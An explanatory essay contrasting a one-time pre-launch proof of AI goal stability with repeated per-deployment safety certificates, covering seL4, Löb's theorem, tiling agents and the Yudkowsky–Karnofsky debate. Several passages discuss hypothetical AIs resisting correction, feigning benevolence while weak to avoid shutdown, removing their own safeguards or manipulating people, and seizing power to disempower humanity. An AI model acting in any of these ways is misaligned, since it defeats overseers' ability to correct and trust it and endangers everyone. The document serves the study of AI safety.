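# One proof before launch or a new certificate for every deployment: two ways to guarantee that AI is safe

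## What are the two approaches, and what does each have to prove?

A mathematical guarantee of AI safety is a proof that an AI system will meet a stated standard of behaviour. A test result is weaker because it shows only how the system behaved in the cases tried. Researchers who want a guarantee disagree about when developers should have to produce it and how much it should cover. Some have aimed for a *pre-launch proof*, a single general guarantee that the AI and all its successors will keep the intended goals. This proof must be complete before anyone starts the AI. Others favour *repeated certification*, in which developers prove a limited guarantee for one use of a system and check it again at each deployment and update.

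The pre-launch proof comes from the Friendly AI programme, which dates from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) and ran through the 2010s at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Repeated certification has a longer history in engineering, where aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices must pass strict safety certification, but it is a newer research programme for advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named that programme and brought together agendas published since 2020.

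### Proofs about programs

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom, an assumption, or a consequence of earlier statements under a fixed rule. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. To apply this to software, someone writes a *specification*, a mathematical statement of which behaviour or effects are acceptable, and then proves that every possible run of the program satisfies it, including runs no tester would have thought to try.

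The operating system kernel seL4 is a good example of what such a proof can guarantee. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs may access which memory. The proof shows that seL4's binary code does what its abstract specification describes and nothing more, and that no program can read or change data without permission. In 2009 the proof covered only the kernel's C source code. Later work extended it to the binary, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

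Even so, the seL4 project warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". A user may expect something of the kernel that is not in the specification. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the theorem's assumptions, which on ARM processors include the correctness of about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code. The proof leaves out roughly 1,200 lines of start-up code, and it assumes that the hardware works as the model predicts and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets do not leak excludes timing channels, which the project knows exist and which let an attacker infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The project advises anyone who doubts the result to worry about these assumptions before the logic.

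It also matters which program the theorem is about. Andronick points out in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a person who downloads seL4 does not necessarily have a verified kernel, because the proofs cover only some of its configurations.

Any proof that an AI is safe likewise shows that a particular program meets a particular specification under particular assumptions, and it can mislead if any of the three differs from what people had in mind. The two approaches use very different programs, specifications and assumptions.

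### The pre-launch proof

The pre-launch proof has to cover a *sovereign AI*, a term from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Pablo's *Sovereign AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as an AI that acts autonomously in the world in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate, while Bostrom's other types have narrower ones. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, describes an oracle, which only answers questions, and a genie, which carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next. The early Friendly AI papers predate the term but are about this kind of open-ended system.

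Such an AI might also improve itself. *Self-modification* is any change that an AI makes to its own program, including replacing itself with a successor. Replacement is included because *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, finds no deep difference between an agent building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals the same over time.

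*Goal stability* means that an AI keeps the same goals when it modifies itself. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) described the task as maintaining an "abstract invariant" in a self-modifying goal system. An invariant is something that stays true at every step of a process, however many steps there are.

The obligation can now go into symbols. Let A₀ be the AI at launch, let G be the intended goal, and let Succ(A₀, t) be the set of all programs that A₀ could have turned itself into, or built as successors, by time t, with A₀ itself included. The developers must prove, before launch:

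> for all t ≥ 0 and all A in Succ(A₀, t): Pursues(A, G)

The formula means that the AI still pursues G at every later time, whatever it has become. The formula has no end date and no list of permitted uses. The only program in it is A₀, because nobody at launch knows what the successors will look like.

The formula uses the verb "pursues", which is much weaker than "achieves". Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) explained this choice in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* using the chess computer Deep Blue. Nobody could establish by inspecting Deep Blue that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searched for winning positions and not for losing ones. They thought strong guarantees about an AI's motivations might be possible because code runs on a chip, which is almost perfectly deterministic, unlike the outside world. An AI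 that fails with one tactic can revise its beliefs and try another, so the pre-launch proof doesn't need a detailed model of the outside world.

To get this saving, someone has to define "pursues" as a property of code. This is fairly easy for Deep Blue, since programmers wrote the search procedure and can point to it, but much harder for a trained neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues run into a similar difficulty when they consider requiring that an AI never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying that would require a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult with black-box models.

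The formula also doesn't include any claim that G is a good goal. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper treats that as separate work. He judged maintaining an invariant "relatively straightforward" in theory, which looks optimistic given the obstacles that later work met, and called designing an invariant that does not wipe out humanity "the hard part". One of his examples is an AI trained to make humans smile that ends up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A flawless proof of goal stability for that AI would guarantee that it kept making them.

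*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines the stability property more carefully than earlier work. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them, relative to a given space of possible modifications. This is a narrower claim than the one in the formula, because an AI with no motive to change its goals could still change them through a bug or a bad prediction about its own new code. A complete pre-launch proof would have to rule that out too.

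### The certificate

In repeated certification, the people who certify a system want to know how it will affect the passengers, the patients or the power grid, whatever its goals may be. A specification about passengers needs more than a description of the program, since a steering command that is harmless on an empty road can be lethal on a crowded one. It also needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and of how its actions affect them. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that without a world model one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, whereas safety usually depends on outcomes.

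The procedure that establishes whether a system meets its specification, given the world model, is the *verifier*. Its product is a *certificate*: a checkable record that a named version of a system meets a named specification under stated assumptions. The period of operation that a certificate covers is its *horizon*. For version v of a system, in use d, over horizon T, with specification S, world model M and a tolerated risk ε, the developers must prove:

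> Pr_M (v, operating in d, violates S within time T) ≤ ε

Suppose a firm wants to certify version 4.2 of the software in a warehouse robot. The use d is one particular warehouse, and T is thirty days. S forbids the robot from touching a person while moving faster than walking pace, ε is one in a million, and M includes the assumptions that the brakes work and that nobody in the aisles runs. If the proof is sound and M is accurate, the chance of a violation in those thirty days is at most one in a million. The certificate does not cover version 4.3, the warehouse next door or the thirty-first day. If somebody runs, the theorem is still true but no longer applies, because one of the assumptions in M is false.

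Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general form, in which a specification is a function that assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set. In the formula above, the value is the probability of a violation and the permissible set runs from 0 to ε. Their world models may also supply a set of probability distributions when using only one would assume too much knowledge, for instance about human behaviour. The bound then has to hold for every distribution in the set.

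*Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) gives a reason for a certificate to name the use as well as the version. It examines neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Such a network produces normalised numbers, and a separate settings record determines which physical movement each number stands for, so an unchanged network with the wrong record moves the robot differently. Before the robot moves, the paper's proposed verifier decodes the same numbers under the intended and the actual settings and measures how far apart the resulting movements would be. A large distance does not prove that every run will fail, because success also depends on the robot's surroundings and on how it recovers from errors. Nor does a small distance certify that the deployment as a whole is safe.

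According to *Controllable AI* (2026), a benchmark measures typical behaviour on a fixed set of tests, which developers can overfit or game, while a certificate does not depend on a particular distribution of prompts and comes with the conditions under which it can fail. The guarantees in that paper mostly concern single features, layers or axes of a model and have not yet been extended to full systems. Certificates also leave a gap between what people wrote down and what they meant. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), which proposes attaching compact proofs to the consequential actions of AI agents, acknowledges that such a proof covers only the encoded formal statement and leaves the rest to governance and risk management.

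### How the two compare

| | Pre-launch proof | Repeated certification |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to prove | The AI pursues goal G | The system violates specification S with probability at most ε, given world model M |
| System covered | The AI at launch and every successor | One named version in one named use |
| Duration | All later times | The horizon T |
| Who checks | The developers before launch; after that, the AI itself as it designs each successor | The developers, and any regulator or outside party with access to the certificate |
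| When they check again | Never, if the proof is right | At each deployment and update, and when the horizon ends |
| Cost of an error | Possibly permanent and global: the AI may pursue a wrong goal and pass it on to its successors | Usually the harm done in that use until someone notices or the certificate lapses; far more if a single failure there is irreversible |

Neither guarantee implies the other. An AI could satisfy the pre-launch formula and still cause a disaster through a false belief, because pursuing G does not ensure achieving it. A system with bad goals could have a valid certificate if nothing it can do in use d within time T would violate S. The certificate would not cover what the system might do with wider access or more time.

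The two approaches are the ends of a range. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale where level 3 is hand-written rules for limited properties and level 7 is a complete encoding of everything humans might want in all contexts. They also allow the time horizon to be anything from a short fixed period to infinity. A certificate with a level 7 specification, an infinite horizon and every successor included would be at least as demanding as the pre-launch proof. It would arguably be more demanding, because it would have to cover outcomes as well as aims.

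A programme can also combine the two approaches, and for some systems it may have to. A certificate applies to one version of a system, and a system that can rewrite itself may become a different version within an hour of the check. The developers can block self-modification, or they can extend the claim to the system's successors, which requires proving a more limited form of goal stability. Demski and colleagues similarly argue that developers of a highly capable AI must ensure not only that it starts out with safe properties, but also that it will not be motivated to remove its safeguards, whether by changing itself or by manipulating people. A programme could perhaps prove that single property once for a whole family of systems and certify everything else for each deployment. The theorems needed for the first part are at an early stage. Demski and colleagues present theirs as mathematical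 sketches and say that results of this kind have a long way to go before they can offer significant practical advice.

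## Why prove everything before launch?

The Friendly AI writers wanted a proof before launch mainly because they expected to lose control of the AI afterwards. They also believed that they could not learn enough about a far more capable system by testing it, and that the workings of a computer program might allow a stronger guarantee. These claims support different conclusions, and only some of them justify requiring a proof.

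### An AI that nobody can recall

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, wanted methods that would still work on an AI far beyond human ability. He therefore ruled out any that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. Such methods might work for a while, he wrote, but would then fail utterly. He also advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force. He called this assumption "conservative" because designers who plan for an AI they can't restrain are still safe if it turns out that they can.

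Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) describes how control passes from the programmers to the AI. During development, the programmers are smarter than the AI and can change its code whether or not it agrees. Once it is much smarter than they are, they probably can't. If its goals then work differently from what they expected, it may resist correction and succeed. Yudkowsky concluded that the one indispensable protection is an AI that does not want to hurt people. He did not object to other precautions, but he thought no plan should depend on them to hold against a smarter opponent.

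An AI could be dangerous without hating anyone. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that people need scarce resources to live, and that an AI with other uses for those resources might take all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy.

All this justifies great effort to make failure unlikely, but it doesn't determine what kind of evidence the developers need. Yudkowsky notes that engineers use formal proof for a chip with 155 million transistors that they cannot patch after sale, but he also holds up as a model civil engineers, who use careful calculation and a safety margin instead. If testing could show that an AI had a one-in-a-billion chance of going wrong, that would be enough even for an irreversible launch.

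### Why good behaviour in tests might not last

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is a story in which the US Army supposedly wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on fifty photographs of tanks among trees and fifty of empty forest, and it classified another hundred photographs perfectly. But the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky could find no first-hand report and warned that the story may be apocryphal, but he thought such failures were a major practical concern.

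He feared the same thing would happen with goals, as with the AI trained to make humans smile. While that AI is weak, it can get smiles only by doing things people like, so its programmers see only good behaviour. Once it is strong enough, it can pursue the same goal by making tiny smiley faces instead. Yudkowsky was criticising Bill Hibbard's proposal to train AIs on human expressions of happiness. Hibbard replied that the tank analogy does not apply to reinforcement learning in general. Yudkowsky and colleagues add a worse possibility, that an AI with bad goals might imitate benevolence while it is weak because its makers would destroy it if they knew.

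MIRI (2014) published a long conversation on this point between Yudkowsky, the institute's director Luke Muehlhauser, and three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the machine learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Yudkowsky said he trusted statistical guarantees to do exactly what they promise. After a thousand successful draws from a barrel, he would put the chance of failure on the next draw below one in a thousand, provided that the draws were independent and came from the same barrel. Laplace's rule of succession gives about the same answer. If every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, then after n successes and no failures the chance that the next trial fails is

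> 1 / (n + 2)

which is 1 in 1,002 for a thousand trials. Starting a superintelligence, in Yudkowsky's view, means drawing from a different barrel, and the formula has nothing to offer there. He doubted that testing could establish even a 90 per cent chance of success.

Steinhardt objected that because the world changes all the time, an AI that relied on shallow patterns would break long before it became dangerous. Any AI that did become dangerous would therefore already be robust to change. Amodei similarly suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs might make crippling mistakes first, in which case safety and competence would tend to go together.

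Yudkowsky answered that he was worried about the programmers misunderstanding what the AI is after, not about the AI misunderstanding the world. The AI in his example knows that a smile is not happiness. He added that reality corrects beliefs in a way that it does not correct values. An AI that thinks objects fall upwards will soon fail at everything. But an error that changes a tenth of an AI's utility function, the numerical scale on which it ranks outcomes, will cause no failed predictions that could alert the rest of the system. This seems a good reply to Steinhardt and Amodei, whose arguments give much stronger reasons to expect a capable AI to have accurate beliefs than to expect it to have the intended goals.

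The barrel argument can be taken too far. *context disaster*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, accepts that early tests give no statistical guarantee about later behaviour, but notes that draws from one barrel can be informative about another if the two are similar. How similar a weak AI is to its stronger successor is partly an empirical question. People can also learn why a system behaves well, which is better evidence than a count of its successes. Yudkowsky complained that programmers could see that an opaque system had recognised the last thousand cats but couldn't look inside to find out why. A proof would be the strongest such explanation, but a partial one would still be useful.

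### Proving what the AI is trying to do

Yudkowsky argued in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic that a standard objection to proving anything useful about an AI doesn't apply when developers choose the design. The objection rests on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953, which shows that no general procedure can determine what function an arbitrary program computes, even one as simple as multiplication. Yudkowsky said engineers can still build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand instead of working with arbitrary ones. He wanted AI developers to do the same and find one design whose good effects they could legitimately assert, without trying to predict what AIs in general would do.

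The guarantee was to cover the AI's motivation because its designers could not list all its actions in advance. Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you can predict the destination because you know where your friend is trying to go. Designers likewise can't predict every action of an AI that is better than they are at choosing actions.

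In the MIRI conversation he explained that the AI would reason about the outside world in probabilities, revising them by Bayes' rule as evidence came in. The designers would prove that it reasons this way, or in a good approximation of it, but they would not prove that its conclusions are true.

Computer chips are nearly deterministic, which makes such a proof possible in principle but isn't a reason to insist on one. Trained neural networks also run on nearly deterministic chips, and their aims are still hard to determine.

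Self-modification provides a stronger reason. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected most AIs to want to keep their goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. But an AI might damage its goals by mistake while rewriting itself. They imagined one that has to make a million code changes in a row without a catastrophic error. Even a tiny independent chance of error at each change would accumulate, so the AI would need a way of checking changes that does not get less reliable as the changes add up.

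Yudkowsky pointed out that a formal proof doesn't become less reliable as it gets longer, even at ten billion steps, provided that a machine checks it. When human engineers verify chips, they choose each intermediate result, a theorem-proving program fills in the steps, and a simple verifier checks them. The program needs the engineers' ingenuity because the number of possibilities it would have to search grows exponentially, and the verifier checks the steps more accurately than people can. Yudkowsky hoped that an advanced AI could both choose the intermediate results and check the steps accurately, and so remain "knowably stable" through a great many changes. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, later turned out to be a serious obstacle.

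This is the only premise that creates a need for proof, or for something almost as reliable. It applies only to an AI that rewrites itself many times with nobody checking the results. If an AI changes rarely and people can examine each new version before it runs, weaker evidence for each version is enough. The institute also didn't expect proof to be sufficient on its own. Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts statistically, prove certain properties of the system and add spare hardware in case a cosmic ray causes a fault.

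### The goal that the proof would protect

A proof that an AI will keep its goal is useful only if the goal is a good one. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky distinguished *technical failure*, in which the code does not work as its programmers think, from *philosophical failure*, in which the code works but they have built the wrong thing. His example of philosophical failure is an AI programmed to bring about communism, or any other political system, by someone who believes it will make people happier. If that belief is false, the AI has no way to reconsider, because its goal is the political system and not people's happiness. Fixing today's moral values in an AI has a similar problem. Yudkowsky and colleagues remark that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to restore slavery.

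Yudkowsky's proposed solution was *coherent extrapolated volition*, which he described in a 2004 paper of that name. In his sense, a person's volition can differ from their decision. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. He would have asked for box B if he had known, so giving him box A does not help him. Yudkowsky's AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where those wishes agreed.

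Three informal quantities determine how far the AI may act on people's extrapolated wishes. *Spread* is how unpredictable someone's wishes would be, *muddle* is how much those wishes contradict each other, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. The AI would need more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to keep it away from one, and distance would weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". If spread and muddle were too great, a young AI was to call a programmer, suspend itself or carry out a controlled shutdown rather than guess, so that the attempt would "fail visibly and safely".

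This is an attractive goal for a sovereign AI because it lets the AI outgrow its makers' moral and factual errors. But it has a serious defect as the G in a theorem, because nobody has defined it. Yudkowsky called the procedure that turns knowledge about Fred into Fred's volition "something complicated", and described spread, muddle and distance as ad hoc quantities that he expected to replace. In the later conversation with Karnofsky and the others, he said he had more or less set the idea aside as too difficult for the time being.

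By then he had also changed his mind about what would take the most work. In 2004 he thought keeping a goal stable would be easier than designing a safe one. In the conversation he expected 10 per cent of the work to go into getting the top-level rule for the AI's values right, and 90 per cent into building the rest of the AI so that this rule kept working as the AI improved itself.

### Karnofsky's objection

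The best-known criticism of the plan came from Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He imagined that the institute had built a superintelligent AI and written a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent people with relevant experience had checked the argument. He still put the probability of catastrophe above 90 per cent if the institute switched the AI on.

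Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. He quoted Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography. Researchers in that field have proved schemes secure and later discovered that the proof was wrong or used a bad definition of security, and they were still making such mistakes after decades of practice. Karnofsky thought the comparison understated the danger. The programmers might formalise their values correctly and find that those values were catastrophic in a way they hadn't foreseen. The AI's model of the world might also contain a flaw that appeared only after the AI had substantially changed its surroundings. His underlying intuition was that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and he thought this one amounted to "placing the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory".

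A rough calculation helps to show what a proof can and can't do about this. For the plan to work as designed, the proof must be valid, the goal must be the right one and the proof's assumptions must hold, so

> P(success) = P(valid) × P(right goal, if valid) × P(assumptions hold, if both)

The hundred experts mainly raise the first factor. If they raise it to 1 and the assumptions have a 90 per cent chance of holding, someone who gives the chosen goal less than about an 11 per cent chance of being right will agree with Karnofsky's estimate, however good the proof is.

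Karnofsky preferred what he called tool AI, such as Google Maps, which calculates a good route, displays it, and lets the user decide whether to follow it. A very capable AI might calculate plans and explain them without carrying them out, which would let people experiment before relying on it. He thought such a tool might even help enough with the theory of Friendliness to make the earlier work on it unnecessary.

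Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, partly agreed. He said he had never claimed that a proof guarantees safety. He thought an AI might work if its designers had proved its self-modification stable, but that with no proofs at all "doom is guaranteed". Safety depended mostly on proving the right thing, and he accepted that the vast majority of goals that sound plausible at first and could be proved stable would also kill everyone. But he disputed Karnofsky's confidence, arguing that human values are only finitely complicated and asking how anyone could know in advance that careful people would fail to capture them nine times out of ten.

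Yudkowsky also doubted that tools were as safe as they sound. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check whether the protein will even fold as predicted. Telling the AI to produce explanations that people find convincing makes it optimise for that too, and a convincing explanation can be false. In the comments, Karnofsky proposed a more exact version based on AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. A program would compute AIXI's best plan and print it, and people would examine the plan and adjust the program until the plans looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's goals refer only to its own sensory inputs, that nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world, and that its predictions would come from internal models people couldn't interpret.

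Karnofsky argued more convincingly about what a proof can achieve, and Yudkowsky largely conceded the point. In the exchange, Yudkowsky supported his claim that doom is certain without a proof no better than Karnofsky supported his figure of 90 per cent. But Karnofsky's remedy was feedback, which helps only while people survive their mistakes and can act on them. If at some point they no longer can, a cautious experimenter will eventually face the same bet.

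### The first critical try

Yudkowsky, who had argued hardest for a pre-launch proof, later dropped that demand but still held that failure would be irreversible. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he wrote that he was not asking for "provable" alignment and did not care what method anyone used. He would accept a powerful AI that performed some decisive task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought even this was out of reach, partly because humanity has to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time an AI operates at a level of intelligence where failure kills everyone.

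Even if people get only one critical try, they can still learn from earlier, survivable ones, and it is not obvious that a critical try has to happen. In *On "First Critical Tries" in AI Alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ties the idea to a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to disempower all of humanity by trying. A single AI might have that ability, or several might have it if they coordinated. Several AIs might also disempower humanity without coordinating, if they all sought power at around the same time. Carlsmith thinks it is plausible, and worth working towards, that no single AI ever gets into such a position. To him, the cases with many AIs look harder to avoid if superhuman systems are at work throughout the economy.

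According to Carlsmith, whether there is a critical try depends partly on how much power people hand over, and to how many systems. The early Friendly AI papers take the handover for granted because they describe plans for a sovereign AI. A developer who certifies an AI for one warehouse assumes that it can't gain that kind of power from inside the warehouse, and has to justify that assumption separately.

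Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) as a gap between "before" and "after". Engineers must do all their alignment work before an AI is able to kill everyone, and they find out only afterwards whether the work was good enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which nobody can reach to repair after launch. They conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and they call for an international ban rather than for developers to find a proof.

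Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk*, objected that the claim of a single shot depends on a sudden jump in AI capability, which the authors barely argue for. If progress were gradual, there would still be a critical try, since some system would be the first that could win. But developers could study a system almost as capable beforehand, and in terms of Yudkowsky's barrels, the two might then be similar enough for tests on one to count as evidence about the other. They would be least similar in the case the Friendly AI programme was concerned with, where the AI rewrites itself a million times after the last test.

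## How would a proof of goal stability work, and how far did it get?

The pre-launch formula makes a claim about every successor that an AI will ever have, and nobody can examine them all. Mathematicians prove claims of this kind by induction. To show that every domino in an endless row will fall, they show that the first one falls and that any falling domino knocks over the next. A proof of goal stability would have the same two parts. Let Good(A) mean that A pursues the intended goal G and approves a successor only if the successor passes a certain check. The developers must prove:

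> Good(A₀)
>
> for all A and B: if Good(A) and A approves B, then Good(B)

Together these lines imply that every later version is good, however many there are. People examine only the first program and the general rule. After launch, each version of the AI checks the next, which matters because later versions may be too complicated for people to check.

Most of the difficulty is in the second line. A approves B because of an argument that B is good, so the line is true only if A never accepts a bad argument. The Friendly AI researchers wanted that argument to be a formal proof, so that its reliability would not decline over many changes. The developers then have to believe that the AI's proof system is *sound*, which means it proves only true statements.

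### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already designed a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. The program, described in his *Gödel Machines* (first issued as a technical report in 2003), starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the program's entire initial code and a utility function. The searcher runs many small programs that output proofs, and when one of them proves that a particular rewrite is useful, the main program carries it out. The main program can replace any part of itself this way, including the searcher.

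A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than continuing to look for others. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, which he restates in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), therefore holds that the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one. But "optimal" is relative to what the machine can prove from its axioms. It would never make the kind of improvements that engineers make to programs every day without proving that they help.

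The machine judges each rewrite by its current utility function. A rewrite that replaced this function would usually score badly under it, so the machine would reject the rewrite. This should keep the machine's goals stable with almost no extra work, but only if the machine can prove useful things about what its rewritten self will do, which is hard.

### What an AI must prove about its successor

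In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) work through the difficulty for an agent with three parts. A *fallback policy* gives a default action for every observation, which can be as cautious as doing nothing. A *suggester*, which may be very clever but which nobody fully trusts, proposes a different action and a proof that this action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A *verifier* checks the proof, and the agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default if it isn't.

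The agent takes either the default action or one it has proved to be at least as good. Anyone who believes the proof system is sound can therefore conclude that the agent never does worse than its default, whatever the suggester proposes.

Now suppose the suggester proposes that agent A replace itself with B, which has the same design but a better suggester. Fallenstein and Soares treat this as an action like any other. They even treat leaving the code alone as choosing a successor, one that happens to be identical. To approve B, A must prove that B will do at least as well as A's default action would, and it can try to do so as follows:

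1. B's default policy is at least as good as A's default action. (Fallenstein and Soares assume that A can prove this from what it knows about the environment.)
2. Whatever B observes, it will either take its own default action or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good. A can establish this by reading B's code.
3. So B will do at least as well as its default policy, and therefore at least as well as A's default.

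Step 3 does not follow from step 2. A knows that B will have a *proof* that its action is good, but it needs to know that the action *is* good. To fill the gap, A needs a further principle for every statement φ of the relevant kind:

> if B's proof system proves φ, then φ

Logicians write this as □φ → φ, where □φ means "φ is provable". An agent *trusts* B's system if it can prove the principle for that system.

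A wouldn't need to trust B if it could check B's proofs itself, but B hasn't found them yet. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explain that this is unavoidable when the successor is smarter. If A could work out what B would do in every scenario, B would not be smarter in any useful sense. Yudkowsky and his co-author Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict minds greater than one's own. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an AI general. Existing verification methods could show that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but a general running a whole war would have to devise strategies that nobody had listed beforehand.

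A therefore has to reason about B abstractly, from the standard that B's proofs will meet. It cannot conclude that B's reasoning is sound on the grounds that B reasons the way A does and A's reasoning is sound. Most people would accept that argument, but it requires A to prove its own soundness, which a consistent formal system cannot do.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb published the relevant theorem in 1955. It applies to any proof system T that has explicit axioms and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic:

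> if T proves "□φ → φ", then T proves φ

Here □ means "provable in T", so □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. Löb showed that T can prove this only for statements φ that it can already prove. If T could prove it for every φ, T would prove every statement, including false ones, so a good proof system cannot prove in general that it makes no mistakes.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ, constructed to mean "if T proves ψ, then φ". Suppose T proves ψ. Then T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ". T also proves that it proves ψ, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that T can describe. So T proves φ. If T also proves □φ → φ, then φ follows. T can carry out all of this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves ψ, then φ". This is what ψ means, so T proves ψ without the initial supposition. By the same steps, T proves φ.

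When φ is "0 = 1", the principle □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent, because 0 = 1 is false and so T must not prove it. Löb's theorem then implies Gödel's earlier result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Soares show that if their agent trusted its own system, it could prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, and its verifier would approve any action.

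So an agent that uses T can't use this argument to justify a successor that also uses T, even an exact copy. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*. A faster theorem prover would not help, because Löb's theorem limits what T can prove, however long the prover searches.

The Gödel machine runs into the same obstacle if it tries to rewrite itself into another Gödel machine with the same proof system. Fallenstein and Soares found a second problem. The machine has to prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged, but it can't rule out that its proof system is inconsistent. If the system is inconsistent, the machine could "prove" that any policy is good, and might by luck pick the best one. It therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

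### Three generations of a dam controller

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each generation a weaker proof system than the one before. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ plus axioms stating the same about T₁.

Suppose agent A controls the gates of a dam and may act only if it has proved that the action will not let water over the wall. A uses T₂ and wants to hand over to B, which uses T₁ and forecasts rain better. B will later want to hand over to C, which uses T₀, and C will want to hand over to D, which also uses T₀.

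| Agent deciding | What it knows about its successor | Can it trust the successor's proofs? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, using T₂ | B acts only on proofs in T₁ | Yes, T₂ has an axiom for this | Approve B |
| B, using T₁ | C acts only on proofs in T₀ | Yes, T₁ has an axiom for this | Approve C |
| C, using T₀ | D acts only on proofs in T₀ | No, T₀ has no such axiom | Reject D |

Building C is one of B's actions, so A's argument for B covers it, even though A has no information about how C works. This induction stops at C. If the designers gave T₀ an axiom saying that whatever T₀ proves is true, then by Löb's theorem C could prove every gate setting safe, including keeping all the gates shut in a flood. Without the axiom, C is harmless, but it has to reject D even if D differs from it only by a corrected spelling mistake in a comment.

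Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts with T₇ and can rewrite itself seven times, but they did not find this very satisfactory. A designer could start with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, enough for the million code changes that Yudkowsky and colleagues had imagined. These systems are all consistent if one accepts a common assumption about very large infinite sets. But the designer would have to set a maximum number of changes before launch, and even the most trivial edit would use up a level. Two copies of the AI at the same level also could not trust each other's proofs.

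### Other ways round the obstacle

Designers could also freeze the verifier and let the AI change anything else, as long as every successor contains an exact copy of the verifier and sends all its actions through it. The AI could confirm this by inspecting the successor's code, without having to prove that the verifier is trustworthy. The designers, who believe the proof system is sound, could carry out the induction themselves from outside.

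This seems the most practical option for anyone who can accept a fixed core. MIRI's researchers wanted a more general solution. Fallenstein and Soares thought a self-improving AI might eventually adopt a very different architecture, perhaps spread over many computers with no single part acting as the agent. A rule tied to one piece of code might have no clear meaning in such a system. The AI also couldn't improve the verifier, and if it ever judged the rule by its consequences, it would face the Löbian obstacle again.

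Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the more general problem in a 2013 paper. They chose the word "tiling" because a tiling agent's design repeats in its successors, like tiles on a floor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced a draft of the paper, credits two MIRI workshops with refining the results. The mathematicians Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano took part in the first workshop. The paper avoids the obstacle in several ways, but its extension to probabilities is crude, and it leaves open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions under uncertainty.

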